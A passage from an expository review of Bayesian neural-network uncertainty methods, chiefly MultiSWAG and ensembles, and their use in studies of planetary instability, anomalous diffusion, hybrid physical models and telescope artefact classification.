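| Sampling | Formula | 0.358 | 14.6% |

Either method works when used throughout, but switching between them after tuning ruins the calibration. Ensembles of 20 had the same problem.

Jordahn and colleagues recommend last-layer methods when memory at prediction time limits the number of networks, and larger plain ensembles otherwise. Gillis and Trappenberg rate some methods that use one deterministic network among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs. These methods measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. They can flag an unfamiliar input with little computation, but they do not provide alternative functions that fit the data.

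Distillation shifts computation from prediction to training, because it requires training the full ensemble first. Kim and colleagues found that the single network can keep most of the ensemble's improvement. However, it loses the information about how much the members disagree. If two members both give a class a probability of 0.5, the input may be ambiguous. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the members have learned different functions, and more data might resolve the disagreement. A distilled network learns to predict the average, 0.5, in both cases.

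### Planetary systems

Three scientific applications use MultiSWAG, and none reports a comparison with a plain ensemble. They show that the method can be practical and well calibrated on a particular problem, but not how much the local Gaussians contributed.

*A Bayesian neural network predicts the dissolution of compact planetary systems* (Cranmer, Tamayo and colleagues, 2021) estimates the instability time of closely spaced planets, which is how long they can orbit a star before two of them come dangerously close. The model starts with a direct simulation of 10,000 orbits of the innermost planet, in which the planets' orbits are recorded at 100 moments. One small network converts each record into 20 features. A second network takes the mean and variance of these features over time and predicts a Gaussian for the logarithm of the instability time. The motion is chaotic, so even an ideal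 model could predict only a distribution.

The two networks have 7,583 parameters between them. MultiSWAG had 30 members and stored 32 copies of these parameters for each, which comes to about 7.3 million numbers, or only 29 MB at four bytes each. The snapshot phase added 50,000 steps to the 500,000 of ordinary training. The researchers were able to draw 10,000 samples for each planetary system.

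The training data were simulated three-planet systems in or near resonance, where the planets' orbital periods are close to simple ratios. On about 20,000 unseen systems, the predicted instability times were typically off by a factor of ten, while chaos limits the typical error to a factor of 2.7 at best. A model with hand-designed features had almost the same typical error, but it overestimated the shortest instability times by about twice as much on a logarithmic scale.

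Cranmer and colleagues checked the uncertainty by dividing each prediction error by the predicted standard deviation. If the uncertainty is right, these ratios should follow a standard Gaussian. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave a p-value of 0.056. The ratios therefore narrowly pass at the usual threshold of 0.05, though with so much data even a small deviation would make them fail. For 10,000 systems, that p-value corresponds to a largest gap of only 1.3 percentage points.

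They also tested the model on systems less like its training data. The typical error rose from a factor of 10 to a factor of 16 for 25,000 systems not chosen to lie near resonances. For five-planet systems, they applied the model to each group of three neighbouring planets and took the shortest predicted time. The predictions followed the overall trend and the dips near resonances, although the model had been trained only on three-planet systems.

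Cranmer and colleagues compared MultiSWAG with Monte Carlo dropout and mean-field variational inference, and chose it because it had the best accuracy and uncertainty estimates on validation data. They give no scores for the other two methods. Both stay near one mode, so the comparison does not show how much of MultiSWAG's advantage comes from using several training runs and how much from sampling around each mode.

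### Diffusing particles

In *Bayesian deep learning for error estimation in the analysis of anomalous diffusion*, Seckler and Metzler (2022) used neural networks to analyse the paths of randomly moving particles, such as molecules in a cell. In ordinary diffusion, the mean squared distance from the starting point grows in proportion to time. In anomalous diffusion, it grows as t^α, with α different from 1. The networks had to estimate α from a single noisy path and identify which of five physical models had produced it.

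The researchers trained on a million simulated paths. For each task and path length, they trained 20 SWAG models and kept the five with the best validation loss, because some training runs get stuck in poor solutions. They then drew ten networks from each of the five. An ensemble of five therefore took 20 training runs, plus the runs needed to tune the learning rate and other settings.

Dropping badly trained networks is sensible, but the method weights the remaining five equally, even though they could still hold very unequal shares of the posterior mass. If two solutions differ by an average of 0.001 nats per path over a million training paths, their log-likelihoods differ by 1,000 nats. Practically all the posterior mass would then lie around the better solution, unless the widths of the peaks compensated.

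The networks were nearly as accurate as the best entries in a 2020 competition on the same problem. They identified the right model for 44.9% of paths with ten steps and 91.7% of paths with 500. Calibration was very good, with an error of 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points for classification. For α, the predicted and observed errors differed by 0.6% to 2.3% on average.

The predicted uncertainties also made physical sense. In one of the five models, the particle's mobility changes in sudden jumps. A path without jumps looks the same as ordinary diffusion, and the networks predicted large errors for such paths. But this ambiguity is in the data, so a single network that outputs a mean and variance could also learn to recognise it. All the test paths came from the same simulator as the training paths. Seckler and Metzler leave unfamiliar kinds of motion and experimental recordings to future work,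 and these are the cases where disagreement between modes should matter most.

### Models that combine equations with networks

In a hybrid physical model, equations describe the known part of a system and a neural network learns the rest. *Hybridndiff-UQ* (Akhare, Luo and Wang, 2026) applied MultiSWAG to such models, using ten members after seeing diminishing returns beyond that number. Each member's Gaussian covered both the network's weights and unknown physical constants.

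One test used the equations of a swinging pendulum,

dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −sin x₁,

and treated the first as unknown. The researchers trained on 20 seconds of simulated, noisy measurements and predicted the next ten. Uncertainty grew in the forecast period, and in the plots it closely matched the uncertainty from 100,000 HMC samples. Training took about five minutes, whereas HMC took more than a day.

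The HMC runs started at minima that gradient descent had found. As in Wilson and Izmailov's toy regression, close agreement between HMC and the ensemble is therefore weak evidence that the ensemble found all the important modes.

Several harder tests gave the model less data. With only the first ten seconds of data, its predictions drifted from the truth and its uncertainty increased. With one measurement per second instead of ten, it underestimated the measurement noise. With data on x₂ alone, its average prediction for x₁ was noticeably wrong, but its uncertainty about x₁ was also much larger. The plots show bands of three standard deviations, which should contain 99.7% of values if the errors are Gaussian. Bands that are too wide would also contain the data, so this check can reveal overconfidence but not underconfidence.

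Akhare and colleagues also modelled two reacting, diffusing substances on a grid, with measurements of only one. The predicted uncertainty was higher where the errors were larger. The estimated diffusion constants were inaccurate, which the researchers attribute to reactions dominating the behaviour. The estimates improved in a further test that raised one constant tenfold and lowered the other tenfold. The researchers did not compare the results with HMC for this larger problem, and all the data were synthetic.

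### Telescope images

Surveys of the night sky find new objects by subtracting an old image from a new one. Most of the apparent detections are artefacts, for example from imperfect alignment or cosmic rays. In *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) trained networks to separate real objects from artefacts without human labels. They added 89,570 artificial supernova-like sources to telescope images and used the 51,550 that the detection software recovered as examples of real objects. They used the 43,607 detections from the original survey as examples of artefacts, although some were certainly real.

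The researchers trained two networks together to cope with the wrong labels, using a variant of a method in which each network selects examples for the other. They compared Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and a hybrid that uses the two networks already trained. The hybrid's calibration was competitive with that of ensembles requiring much more computation. A survey that has to classify many detections quickly may therefore not need many complete networks if calibration is the main concern.

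The test data limit this conclusion. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues selected well-measured objects and labelled them by hand, leaving 306 objects with 4,820 detections, of which 53% were real. They note that this selection does not represent the full stream of alerts. Calibration depends on how common each class is. Suppose a classifier gives some test detections an 80% probability of being real, and 80% of them are. If 1% of the detections in the full stream were real, and each class otherwise looked the same, only 3.5% of the detections with that score would be real.
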